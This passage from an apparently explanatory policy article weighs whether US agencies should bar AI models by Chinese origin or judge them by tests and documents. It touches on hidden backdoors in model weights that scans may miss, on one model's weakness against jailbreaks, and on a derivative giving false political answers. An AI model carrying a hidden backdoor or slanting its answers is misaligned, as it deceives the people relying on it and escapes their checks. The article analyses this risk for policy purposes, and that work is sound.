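| Composer 2 | American | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Allows | Bans |
| DeepSeek's R1 distilled into Llama | Chinese | Meta's Llama | Bans | Allows |
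| Inkling, fine-tuned partly on data from Kimi | American | Thinking Machines' own | Allows | Allows |

A rule on lineage deals better with the renamed derivative, but it would allow the Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, which gives some false answers on Chinese politics. A rule banning models trained on any Chinese data would cover that model and Inkling, but it would be nearly impossible to enforce from the weights alone.

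### Rules on origin or rules on evidence?

The best argument for rules on origin is that tests can't settle what worries governments most, whether a model contains a backdoor. A clean scan only modestly lowers the probability of one, and a developer under Chinese jurisdiction might have to obey an order that outsiders would never see. The committees also argue that acting before agencies depend on Chinese models would be cheaper than replacing them later. American carriers kept buying Huawei's equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

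The comparison with Huawei is only partly accurate. Network equipment needs updates from its maker for years, and each update is a chance to interfere. A downloaded model keeps working without contact with its developer, and its owner can block its internet access. Isolation removes only some of the risk, because the model can still write insecure code or slanted text.

The argument for judging each model by tests and documents is that they measure the danger itself. R1-0528's weakness against jailbreaks would be just as good a reason to keep it out of a public service if it were Canadian. Similarly, Uren thinks the committees' warning that ordinary evaluations may miss problems applies to any AI system, and that organisations should allow for this wherever a model was made.

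Rules on origin can also reduce the information they depend on. If a company would lose its federal customers by naming DeepSeek as its base model, it has a reason to leave the name out. It would have less reason to hide the name under a rule that required disclosure and based decisions about the model on evidence.

The remaining uncertainty about a model matters more when the model can reach critical systems. Suppose that after testing, a buyer still estimates a 0.6% chance of a backdoor (an invented figure). If the model will run in a power company's control software, where a backdoor would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $600,000, so it is sensible to pay $50,000 more for a model with a better-documented origin. If the model will only summarise public documents and the worst case would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $600, and the extra $50,000 isn't worth paying.

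This favours restricting models by origin in a small number of sensitive systems and relying on tests and documents for everything else. The chairmen seemed close to that view in July, when they called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" in a letter to DoorDash, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Their November proposal to ban Chinese-developed models from all federal systems goes further, since it would treat an isolated tool for sorting public comments the same as one that handles tax records. For sensitive systems, the rule would have to cover a model's lineage as well as its publisher, and agencies would need the right to inspect a supplier's weights.
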